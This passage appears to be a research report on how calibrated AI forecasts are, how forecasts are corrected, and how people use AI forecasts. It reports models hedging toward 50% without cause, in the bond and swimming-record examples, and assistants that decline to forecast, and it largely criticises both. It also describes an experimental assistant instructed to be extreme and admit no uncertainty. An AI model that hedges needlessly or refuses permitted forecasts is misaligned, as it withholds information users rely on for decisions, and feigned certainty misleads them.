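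There is some evidence that the trained models do more than repeat one hedge. Before training, the largest model gave Woody Allen as the director of *Anything Else* and Bruce Beresford as the director of *Two of Us*, both without hedging. After training, it gave Allen as "very likely" the director of the first film. For the second, it gave a different name and labeled that person "unlikely" to be the director. An answer labeled "unlikely" is awkward to read, but it clearly warns the reader not to rely on it.

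Faithful hedges can still be badly calibrated. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the method counts it as fully confident and trains it to say "certain". The reader then learns that the model is consistent, which is useful only if its consistent answers are usually right.

### Hedges in other languages

Researchers have mostly studied hedges in English. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) extended the work to French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. On multiple-choice questions, they found that models' confidence was better calibrated in English than in the other languages, whether they measured it inside the model or from what the model wrote.

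Calibration also got worse when models put their confidence into words or numbers. The models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across repeated answers and by hedging words, and the numbers they stated were the worst. Requiring a model to state its confidence therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will get the model's best estimate.

Readers of different languages also interpret hedges differently. Between seven and ten native speakers of each language judged how confident 80 hedged answers sounded. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least confident answers higher probabilities than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers gave the most confident answers lower probabilities. The groups were small, but the differences suggest that a required phrase could sound weaker in one language than in another, even when translated accurately. Terranova and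 colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Rathi and colleagues argue that people's reliance on AI varies by culture. Developers would therefore need to test a hedge with readers in each language.

### From facts to forecasts

Almost all of these experiments used questions that already had an answer, such as the dose of a drug or the director of a film. Some of the benefit of hedging came from people looking up the answer. Participants who saw first-person hedges reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Since forecasts are harder to check, a hedge on a forecast may prevent fewer mistakes than a hedge on a fact.

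Accurate hedges could be more valuable for forecasts than for the questions in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, where participants recognized doubtful answers but could not supply better ones. The importer doesn't need a better answer, because she can reroute her shipment if the chatbot's wording reliably indicates that the chance of a strike is above 20%.

Trust may also work differently for forecasts. A confident answer about a drug dose is a mistake if the dose is wrong, but when a calibrated forecaster gives many events a 90% chance, about one in ten won't happen. If people punish each of these misses as harshly as participants in the houseplant and physics experiment punished wrong answers, developers will be tempted to make their systems sound less confident than they are.

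The usual measure of faithfulness could reward false certainty. Suppose a chatbot consistently estimates a 30% chance of a strike. If the importer asks it ten times for a yes or a no, it may answer "no" every time, because a strike is less likely than not. The measure would then count its confidence as 1, and the training method would teach it to write that there will certainly be no strike. The importer would leave her shipment where it is, although at 30% she should reroute it. To avoid this, a developer would have to match the hedge to the chatbot's estimate rather than to how consistently it answers "no".

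## The calibration of AI forecasters

By July 2026, the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly publishes new yes-or-no questions about future events. Half of a system's score comes from questions on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price can be read as the event's probability. The other half comes from questions about data such as share prices and economic statistics. ForecastBench measures accuracy with the Brier score.

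Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI bots with professional forecasters on the same questions. In its Summer 2026 tournament, the professionals led the top bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Metaculus scores forecasters on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and one point is worth about 1% more probability. A lead of 0.26 points is like giving the right answer a 50.13% chance when the bots give it 50%. A tournament with few questions can miss a real gap, so this result doesn't prove that the two groups are equally good.

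AI agents have also caught up with some prediction markets. Wang and colleagues compared the agents' forecasts with Polymarket prices on 54 questions. When the agents could search for news, six of the eight models came close to the market's accuracy, and the best three did slightly better than the market. Without search, all eight did worse.

A blanket hedge does more harm when forecasts are better, because it hides more information. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, had a Brier score of 0.234 when Li and colleagues tested it on events after its training, worse than the 0.216 it would have scored by always forecasting the base rate. Readers who knew the base rate would therefore have lost nothing if one vague phrase had replaced the model's numbers. GPT-6 Astra scored about 0.173 in tests by Wang and colleagues, and replacing its forecasts with a phrase that readers take to mean 50% would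 worsen that score to 0.25. If readers stand to lose 100 and the probabilities at which they would act are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the phrase would make them lose almost 4 more per event.

### A system that corrects its own caution

Even accurate AI forecasts can be too cautious. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system that the investment firm Bridgewater built on OpenAI's o3 model. It makes a forecast in three steps:

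- Ten agents research the question separately, and each gives a probability.
- A supervisor agent looks for points on which they disagree and searches for evidence to settle them. It replaces the average of the ten forecasts only if it has high confidence in its revision.
- A formula moves the result away from 50%.

On 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the system had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the median superforecaster estimate, 0.1221 for o3 alone and 0.1451 for the public. Its lead over the superforecasters could be due to chance. On 1,610 harder questions about politics, economics and technology, it did worse than the market price, with a score of 0.1258 against 0.1106.

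Alur and colleagues added the last step because they found that language models hedge toward 50%. They write, for example, that a model might give 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. Even when an outcome was certain, models often gave it 95%, on the grounds that something unexpected might happen. Changing the instructions did little to prevent this.

The researchers suspect that the habit comes from training on human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce the kind of answers that people rate highly. Raters might well prefer a modest forecast to a bold one, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

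In one of their two examples of o3's reasoning, the model forecast whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise between July 21 and August 20, 2024. It put the share of months in which such indexes rise at about 61% and started from an estimate of 62%. It then lowered its forecast to 60% to account for risks such as the US central bank signaling that interest rates would stay high. The index rose.

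The other question asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-meter freestyle on August 20. The record had stood for 14 years, so the model gave it a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week. It then named two small risks: a fast swim at a trial or relay in Paris, and a change to the Wikipedia page that would be used to settle the question. It cut its forecast from 98% to 97% to "hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns", and Cielo kept the record.

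These examples show the habit more clearly than they show any harm from it. For the bond index, 60% is as close to the historical frequency as 62% is, and a single rise can't show which forecast was better. The swimming question covered the Paris Olympics, when records are more likely to be broken, so some extra doubt was reasonable. Still, the adjustment raised the stated chance of a broken record from 2% to 3%, which could change the decision of someone who acts at a probability as low as 3%, as the raisin growers do.

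### Platt scaling

The formula in the last step is a simple form of Platt scaling, a standard way to correct probabilities. It works on the odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. One takes the logarithm of the odds, multiplies it by a constant and converts the result back into a probability. If *p* is the original forecast and *a* is the constant, then:

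log-odds of the corrected forecast = *a* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A forecast of 60% has odds of 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405. Multiplying that logarithm by √3, or about 1.73, gives 0.702, which corresponds to odds of 2.02 and a probability of 67%. Multiplying by the same constant changes other forecasts as follows.

| Original forecast | 10% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 85% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
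| Corrected forecast | 2% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 95% | 99.8% |

Alur and colleagues prove that multiplying a forecast's log-odds by *a* is equivalent to applying the extremizing formula that Mandel and Barnes used on Canadian intelligence forecasts. Both methods raise the odds to the power *a*, which becomes clear for the extremizing formula when its top and bottom are divided by *f*ᵃ, where *f* is the stated probability. Full Platt scaling can also shift all forecasts up or down, but Bridgewater's system doesn't use that option.

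The correction lowered the Brier score of the average of ten o3 forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076, an improvement of almost 6%. The researchers took the constant, √3, from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to their questions, which makes the gain more credible than if they had chosen a constant to suit the answers. When they fitted the correction to a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, which is still better than no correction but shows that the best adjustment varies between question sets.

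The best constant for Bridgewater's system on these questions would have been 2.27, which turns 68% into 85%. By that measure, the system's forecasts were too cautious, but less so than in the illustration, where caution reduced 85% to 60%. Turning 60% back into 85% would take a constant of about 4.3.

Superforecasters were also too cautious. Moving their combined forecasts away from 50% with a constant of 1.72, close to √3, would have improved them. Superforecasters are people, so language model training can't be the only reason forecasts end up too close to 50%.

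### When the correction hurts

Platt scaling adds no information about which side of 50% a forecast belongs on. It moves a 60% forecast to 67% whether or not the event will happen. If the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.11. If it doesn't, the error rises from 0.36 to 0.45, which is a larger change.

The correction helps only if events forecast at 60% happen more than about 63% of the time, the midpoint between the original forecast and the corrected one. If they happen 60% of the time, the forecaster was already calibrated, and the correction makes it overconfident. If they happen less often, the forecaster was already overconfident, and the correction makes it more so.

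Most of the improvement Alur and colleagues measured came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. The formula barely moves forecasts near 50%, and those near 0 or 100% have little room to improve.

Platt scaling can make a wrong forecast worse. Wang and colleagues asked AI agents whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. The models put the chance between 72% and 99%, because industry forecasts were well above that figure. Some models also found pessimistic forecasts but treated them as unlikely extremes. The film earned $43.1 million, less than anyone had publicly predicted. Platt scaling with a coefficient of √3 would have raised even the most cautious model's forecast from 72% to 84%.

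### More cautious than the market

Other researchers have found signs of caution by comparing models with prediction markets. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, tested 23 models on questions from the prediction market Kalshi, about three-quarters of which concerned sports. Each model received the same news reports and the market's current prices.

In a sample of 100 events, the models usually gave lower probabilities than the market to outcomes that later happened. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave an extreme forecast, even when the market price implied near certainty. GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the market price. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave a slightly more extreme forecast than the market when the price was around 50–60%, but it rarely gave one near 100%.

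Comparing a model's forecasts with the market's only on events that happened can make sensible doubt look like excessive caution. Suppose the market gives ten events a 90% chance, a model gives them 80%, and eight of them happen. On these ten events, the model is perfectly calibrated and the market is overconfident. But anyone who looked only at the eight events that happened would find the model's forecast too cautious every time.

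The results for all 1,367 events suggest that some of the models' doubt was justified. Yang and colleagues found that the market had an average calibration error of 0.069, or about 7 percentage points. All five models they discuss in detail had smaller errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest of the five, at 0.067, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the smallest, at 0.041, even though it avoided extreme forecasts.

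Bridgewater's system uses o3, which was the best calibrated of the 23 models. The model's forecasts below 10% and above 90% were almost always right. The caution that Alur and colleagues corrected may therefore come partly from how their system uses o3.

### The same correction on a newer model

A later study from Bridgewater, which shares only one author with the first, found no benefit from the correction. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. The model's Brier score was 0.1517, and Platt scaling with √3 made it slightly worse, at 0.1542. They did not test whether the difference could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the correction does harm. But the result is hard to reconcile with a large, general bias toward 50%.

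Averaging ten forecasts for each question helped much more, lowering the score to 0.1417. Shrinking all the probabilities toward zero also helped slightly, lowering it to 0.1498. This suggests that GPT-5.1's forecasts were too high overall, which moving them away from 50% can't fix.

Yuan and colleagues mainly wanted to stop models from contradicting themselves. They asked GPT-5.1 for the chance that an event would happen and, separately, for the chance that it wouldn't. The two answers should add up to 100%, but the total was typically off by about 22 percentage points, or about 27 after Platt scaling. Averaging ten forecasts for each question reduced the error to about 11 points.

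The researchers then trained a smaller model to compare the forecasts for related questions, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise them together. This lowered the Brier score to 0.1375 and removed most of the contradictions. The score improved by 9% when the smaller model could see the reasoning, but by less than 3% when the researchers hid it. Most of the improvement therefore came from reconsidering the evidence, which a fixed adjustment for confidence cannot do.

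Inspectors can quickly test a chatbot's forecasts for contradictions without waiting for outcomes. Anyone can ask for the probability that a strike will happen and the probability that it won't, then check that the two add up to 100%. A chatbot that answered 50% to every question would pass this test, but it would fail if asked about each of four rival candidates for one job, because its answers would add up to 200%.

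### Calibration by model

Calibration differed greatly between models in the autumn 2026 benchmarks. The table gives results for the three models whose calibration error Wang and colleagues report, with their accuracy index converted into Brier scores.

| Model | Brier score without search | Brier score with search | Calibration error with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 | 0.058 |
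| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.233 | 0.139 |

GPT-6 Astra may be close to perfectly calibrated. The researchers sorted 287 questions into ten bands, which left so few in each that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a calibration error of about 0.05 or 0.06 by chance. The other two models' errors are probably too large to be due to chance alone.

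Search usually improves calibration as well as accuracy. It reduced the calibration error of seven of the eight models, but raised that of Qwen3.6-35B from 0.125 to 0.139. For example, South Korea's central bank raised its interest rate in July 2026. Without search, the models had put the chance of no change at 60–83%, based on a long run of unchanged rates. With search, which showed that the bank's committee was split and that inflation was rising, none put it above 30%.

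A calibration error doesn't show whether a model is too cautious or too confident, and Wang and colleagues don't report which it was. Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence of overconfidence. In KalshiBench, a 2025 test with 300 questions from Kalshi, leading models were systematically overconfident, and most did worse than if they had always predicted the base rate.

In their own tests without search, Li and colleagues describe Claude models as converging on "the same hedged predictions". The average correlation between the four models' errors rose from 0.53 to 0.75 on events after their training. The models may have been cautious in the same way, but they could also have made the same confident mistakes.

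They split the Brier score into its parts only for Claude Opus. On events after its training, its score of 0.193 consisted of a calibration error of 0.012, minus a resolution of 0.034, plus an outcome uncertainty of 0.215. Perfectly calibrating its forecasts would therefore improve the score to 0.181, while replacing every forecast with the base rate would worsen it to 0.215. Correcting a model's forecasts can thus be better than discarding them, even when they are only slightly more informative than the base rate.

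### Accuracy by topic

AI models differ in which topics they forecast badly, as these Brier scores from Li and colleagues show. This would make it hard for a regulator to require stronger hedges only on the topics where forecasts are poor.

| Topic | Questions | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 115 | 0.123 | 0.129 | 0.210 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.159 | 0.170 | 0.274 |
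| Cryptocurrency | 178 | 0.164 | 0.165 | 0.203 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.179 | 0.219 | 0.220 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.229 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102 | 0.229 | 0.149 |

Geopolitics was the best topic for Claude Opus 4.1 and the worst for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, so a warning that suited one version could be wrong for the next. However, 34 questions are too few to say much about either model.

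Results also vary with the choice of questions. Weather was among the best topics for Claude models in these tests. But across Wang and colleagues' eight models, weather questions averaged 49.8 on their accuracy index, slightly worse than the 50 a forecaster would score by always answering 50%. Health was the best topic, at 63.2. Their weather set had only 13 questions, and tomorrow's temperature is much easier to forecast than next month's. Neither team measured calibration by topic, so these results can't show which topics models sound too sure about.

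### Why the two Bridgewater studies disagree

The two studies of Platt scaling differ in several ways that could explain their opposite results.

| | Alur and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
| Questions | 498, from July 2024 | 1,587, from May to July 2026 |
| Forecast before correction | Average of ten | Single forecast |
| Brier score before correction | 0.1140 | 0.1517 |
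| Brier score after correction | 0.1076 | 0.1542 |

GPT-5.1 may be less cautious than o3. It was instructed to be well calibrated and warned that the scoring would penalize overconfidence. That warning should have made it more cautious, so the failure of the correction is more surprising. The newer questions may also have been harder, which would have put more of the forecasts on the wrong side of 50%, where the correction does harm.

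Averaging is probably an important part of the explanation, because an average can be too cautious even when none of the forecasts in it is. Suppose two agents initially think a strike is 50% likely. One finds that the union has called a vote, and the other finds that wage talks have collapsed. Either piece of evidence alone justifies a forecast of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If they are independent, someone who knew both would multiply the odds, giving 49 to 9, or 84%. But the average of the two forecasts is 70%.

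Averaging also makes forecasts more cautious near the ends of the scale, where a forecast can err further in one direction than in the other. If three agents give 99%, 95% and 80%, their average is 91%, although the middle forecast is 95%. Moving the average away from 50% corrects for both effects. Combining forecasts would also explain why the superforecasters' median estimates needed almost the same correction as the AI system's, since each median came from about eight people's forecasts.

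Single forecasts have the opposite problem, because random variation makes them look overconfident. Each time a model answers a question, it may find different articles or weigh them differently. Suppose its answers to one question average 70% but range from 55% to 85%. An answer of 85% is then partly luck, and events given such answers will happen less than 85% of the time. This effect can cancel out a model's tendency to shade its forecasts toward 50%.

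The variation seems to have been larger in the second study. Judging by how much averaging improved the scores, a single forecast typically differed from the model's long-run average by about 7 percentage points for o3 and 10 for GPT-5.1. The correction would have exaggerated those random errors along with the useful information.

This explanation fits the results, but neither team reports testing it directly by applying the correction to single forecasts from o3 and to averages from GPT-5.1. Random variation also can't explain the swimming forecast, which o3 deliberately lowered. Most likely, models do hedge some forecasts, and averaging adds to this caution while random errors in single forecasts hide it.

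When the importer asks a chatbot about a strike, she usually gets a single answer, not the average of ten. Evidence that Bridgewater's system is too cautious therefore doesn't mean she should read the chatbot's 60% as 67%.

### One rule for three models

Suppose a regulator requires every AI system to hedge by halving the distance between each forecast and 50%. The rule applies to three models, all of which can separate events with a 75% chance of happening from events with a 25% chance. The two kinds of event are equally common, and the models differ only in the probabilities they assign. The table shows their Brier scores, with Platt scaling for comparison.

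| Model | Its forecasts | Score without the rule | Score with the rule | Score with Platt scaling (√3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% or 40% | 0.210 | 0.228 | 0.194 |
| Calibrated | 75% or 25% | 0.188 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Overconfident | 95% or 5% | 0.228 | 0.188 | 0.247 |

The cautious model's 60% already understates a 75% chance, and the rule lowers it further, to 55%. The calibrated model loses almost as much accuracy, because the rule turns its correct 75% into 62.5%. Only the overconfident model improves. Its 95% becomes 72.5%, which happens to be close to the true 75%.

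A rule that made every model give more confident forecasts would be no better. Platt scaling helps the cautious model, makes the calibrated one overconfident and gives the overconfident one a score almost as bad as always answering 50%. Correcting each model's forecasts using its own track record would give all three a score of 0.188, because their forecasts contain the same information. Replacing every forecast with a single vague phrase that readers took to mean 50% would give all three a score of 0.25, worse than any in the table.

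Pulling forecasts toward 50% also creates contradictions when there are more than two possible outcomes. If four candidates are competing for one job, their chances should add up to 100%. Moving each chance halfway to 50% makes them add up to 150%, whatever the original numbers were.

A regulator can't avoid these problems by labeling each model as cautious or overconfident, because the same model can be either, depending on how a developer uses it. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their system on live prediction markets with and without search. On the 64 markets that had closed by the end of the test, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. A score above 0.25 is possible only if many forecasts are on the wrong side of 50%, so without search the system should have been much less confident. A developer would have to measure a model's calibration again after changing the search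 tool or the number of forecasts being averaged.

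## People forecasting with an AI assistant

A person who receives a calibrated AI forecast may copy it, ignore it or mix it with a guess of their own. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave each of 991 people one of three chatbots and measured how accurate the people's forecasts were.

The careful assistant ran on GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time. The researchers told it to act as a superforecaster, which meant starting from base rates (how often similar things had happened) and giving a best estimate with a range around it. The overconfident assistant ran on the same model, but they told it to ignore base rates, take an extreme view, admit no uncertainty and still sound reasonable. The control group's assistant ran on DaVinci-003, a much weaker model, and was instructed, "You do not provide forecasts at all". Everyone had to use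 their assistant at least once.

On November 21, 2023, participants forecast six quantities for the end of that year and could enter any number. They earned $5 each, and three people drawn at random from the ten best forecasters won another $100. The researchers avoided rewarding only first place because that can encourage extreme guesses.

The error on each question was the distance between the forecast and the true value. The researchers divided it by the standard deviation of the control group's errors so that they could compare questions with different units, such as rubles and flights. They also limited the influence of very large errors. The table shows people's average errors and the errors of the two forecasting assistants when the researchers asked them directly.

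| Quantity | Careful assistant's own forecast | Overconfident assistant's own forecast | People's error, control | People's error, careful assistant | People's error, overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index of US transport shares | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
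| Commercial flights in operation | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Rubles per US dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Compared with the control group, people's errors were 24% smaller with the careful assistant and 28% smaller with the overconfident one. The difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance. Without the Bitcoin question, the reductions were 41% and 29%, and the careful assistant was significantly better. The researchers left out that question only after seeing the data, so the second comparison needs a new test.

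### Why an overconfident assistant could help

The overconfident assistant's forecasts were worse than the careful one's on all six questions, but it still helped people. Many participants probably didn't know roughly how large the numbers should be. An estimate that is 46% too high is a great improvement for someone who might otherwise be wrong by a factor of ten.

Most of the overconfident assistant's advantage came from preventing wildly inaccurate answers. On the Bitcoin question, some participants seem to have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin. People with the overconfident assistant were at most half as likely to enter a number that looked like a price, and their median answer was about 100,000 times higher.

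An assistant that prevents wild forecasts can still make the other forecasts less accurate. Suppose five people estimate how many ships will wait outside a port, and the true number is 100. Without help, they answer 5, 90, 100, 120 and 1,000, for an average error of 205. If they all copy an assistant that answers 150, the average error falls to 50, but their median answer, which was exactly right, is now 50 too high.

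Something similar seems to have happened in the experiment. Excluding the Bitcoin question, the median forecast had an error of 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 in the group with the careful assistant and 0.28 in the group with the overconfident one. An organization that combines its employees' forecasts could therefore lose accuracy by giving them an overconfident assistant, even if most employees' individual forecasts improve.

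If the assistant helps because forecasters know little about the subject, we might expect less skilled forecasters to gain more. Schoenegger and colleagues found no such difference, but they measured skill with only three short questions, on subjects such as gasoline prices and earthquakes. Someone who forecasts those well may know nothing about Bitcoin's computing power.

The benefit may not extend to probabilities, because people already know that the scale runs from 0 to 100%. If the importer knows nothing else about the chance of a strike, she can assume 50%, which can be more accurate than an overconfident chatbot's forecasts.

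### Assistants that decline to forecast

The control group did worse with an assistant that gave no estimates, but that assistant was also much less capable. The results therefore don't show that refusing to forecast caused the difference. A strong model could have declined to forecast and still explained that Bitcoin's computing power is different from its price. To measure the effect of refusing to forecast, researchers would have to give two groups the same model and let it forecast for only one of them.

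The experiment can't isolate the effect of hedging either. The careful assistant gave ranges and the overconfident one did not, but their estimates also differed greatly in accuracy. No group received a blanket hedge. Every group had an AI assistant, so the results don't show whether a silent assistant is better than none.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a small pilot study that included an assistant designed to withhold answers. In the main part of the study, 77 people worked in teams of three but made individual forecasts on Polymarket questions. Some had no AI, and the others had one of four language models. Ming then sorted the AI users by how they worked with the model.

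| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly copied the AI | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four AI models alone, on average | | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI had an average score of about 0.136, only slightly better than the score without AI. Scores differed greatly between people who used the AI in different ways. Those who used it to check a guess did worse than if they had always answered 50%, apparently because the AI strengthened their first opinion. People weren't randomly assigned to these methods, so the differences may reflect the people more than the methods.

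Another 30 people used a weak model that asked questions to prompt their reasoning instead of answering. The people Ming classed as likely copiers scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI. Thirty percent reasoned back and forth with the model, compared with 21% in the main study, but with so few people the increase could easily be due to chance. Satisfaction was very low, at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. As in the larger experiment, the assistant that declined to forecast also ran on a less capable model, so the study can't separate the two effects.

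An assistant that makes people do their own thinking could have benefits that a Brier score doesn't measure. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economics writer Harford (2026) argues that the process of forecasting is often valuable as well as the resulting number. Scenario planning, for example, brings experts and decision-makers together to consider what might happen. Harford compares relying on an AI forecast to having a language model write an essay, which deprives the person of the chance to think it through.

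This is a good argument for a company to hold its own planning exercise before it looks at an AI forecast. It is a weaker argument for making the AI refuse, because people can do the exercise and still use the forecast, and an importer who has to decide by tonight may need only the number. A blanket hedge would not provide the missing experience either, since she can read "forecasts can be wrong" without thinking about dockworkers.

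### Following, discounting and averaging

People who receive an AI forecast usually move part of the way toward it rather than adopting it completely or ignoring it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a game in which 69 students acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. They made a first forecast, saw a recommendation and then made a final forecast.

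Students gave a recommendation an estimated weight of 0.65 in their final forecast when it was labeled as coming from a city AI system. A student who first said 400 and saw a recommendation of 600 would therefore end up at about 530. The weight was 0.55 when the label was an outside AI assistant or a human expert. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance, so the labels did not reflect real differences between AI and human advice.

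In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided an imaginary pension balance among 11 investments, then saw either a risky or a cautious portfolio recommended by AI. Eighty-one percent changed their choices, and almost all of them moved toward the recommendation, typically covering about half the distance. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. A short explanation of the advice had no detectable effect. The AI recommended what to do rather than forecasting an outcome, and the experiment did not vary how certain the advice sounded.

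Partial adjustment is sensible when people also know something useful, but they are bad at judging when to adjust more. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* tested this with forecasts of demand for 20 products. People tended to give the algorithm's forecast the same weight whether or not they had valuable information that it lacked, which raised their errors by 20–61%.

In a second experiment, telling people which factors the algorithm had considered reduced their errors by 25%. In a third, encouraging them to depart from its forecast only when they had information it lacked reduced errors by 34%. An AI system could help the importer in the same way by listing the evidence behind its forecast. If she knows the union canceled its vote this morning and the list doesn't include that, she has a specific reason to lower the estimate.

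People who average forecasts in this way already hedge the chatbot's forecast themselves. Suppose someone has no opinion about whether a strike will happen, so she starts from 50% and gives the chatbot's forecast half the weight. If the chatbot says 10%, she ends up at 30%. If a rule has already moved the chatbot's forecast from 10% to 30%, she ends up at 40%. If she takes precautions when the probability is above 35%, she would now pay for one she doesn't need.

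The same habit protects people from an overconfident chatbot, because it moves the forecasts toward 50% as a hedging rule would. The rule would add little protection for them, though it could still help someone who copies every forecast.

More accurate forecasts don't always lead to better decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh et al., 2026) cites a study of a bakery business in which AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste but also lowered sales. Perhaps the shops had fewer spare loaves when demand was unexpectedly high. If a lost sale costs more than an unsold loaf, the baker should make more loaves than the best estimate, and how many more depends on how uncertain the forecast is. A range that widens on uncertain days would help the baker choose that number.

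### When several AI systems agree

People can also check an AI forecast by asking another system. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Alexander (2026) asked a specialized AI forecaster whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance, a second company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

If AI systems tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement on a forecast is weaker confirmation than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. A human forecaster who hasn't consulted an AI is therefore probably a more useful check on an AI's forecast than a second AI is.

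If many people consult similar models, their forecasts could also become less independent. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved toward those of the AI models, but Spiro found no clear effect after accounting for the tendency of both to move toward the truth.

This is weak evidence that AI had no influence. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. It also compared the community's forecasts with those of much later models, which nobody could have consulted in early 2023. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled.

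People can still add information when they forecast alongside AI. Chakravorti and colleagues set up markets in which people and trained computer programs bet on whether other researchers could replicate 30 published findings. These mixed markets were at least as accurate as program-only markets in most fields, but less accurate in marketing and education. Each field had only five findings, so the exceptions may be due to chance.

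### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned plain numbers, blanket hedges and varying hedges to the same forecasts and measured the resulting decisions. The closest experiment, in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026), used forecasts attributed to human experts. Its 296 participants played the operator of an electrical circuit in an area with a high fire risk. They saw charts of the expected wind speed, with a range around it, and decided whether to shut off the power in case the wind exceeded 50 miles per hour.

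Participants earned 5 cents for each right choice. Shutting off the power cost 2 cents, and leaving it on in dangerous wind cost 10 cents, so a shutdown was worthwhile when the chance of dangerous wind was above 35%. Some charts had a caption saying that the forecasters had low confidence in the prediction, others had one saying that they had high confidence, and the rest had no caption.

The low-confidence caption made decisions worse on both sides of the threshold. When the chance of dangerous wind was 25%, people shut off the power more often than they did without a caption, and each needless shutdown cost them 2 cents on average. When the chance was 50% or 75%, they shut it off less often, and leaving it on cost them an average of 3 or 8 cents each time. The high-confidence caption made little difference except at 95%, where it led more people to shut off the power.

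These were mistakes because the chance of dangerous wind depended only on the chart, so participants would have done best to ignore the captions. A required hedge on a sound forecast could do the same kind of harm. However, the captions changed from chart to chart, which gave people a reason to think they mattered. People might learn to ignore a warning that appeared on every chart. A caption that matched the forecast's real reliability could have improved their decisions.

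Expressions of doubt can help in tasks other than forecasting. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people made better decisions with hedged AI messages than with generic ones, though they found the exchange less smooth.

Researchers could run the missing comparison using a few hundred forecasts with known outcomes from a calibrated model. One group would see the plain numbers, another the same numbers with a fixed warning, and a third the same numbers with a hedge matched to the model's confidence. Participants would need different thresholds for acting on a forecast. Each would also need to make many decisions, because they might stop noticing the fixed warning and would need time to learn whether to trust the varying hedge.
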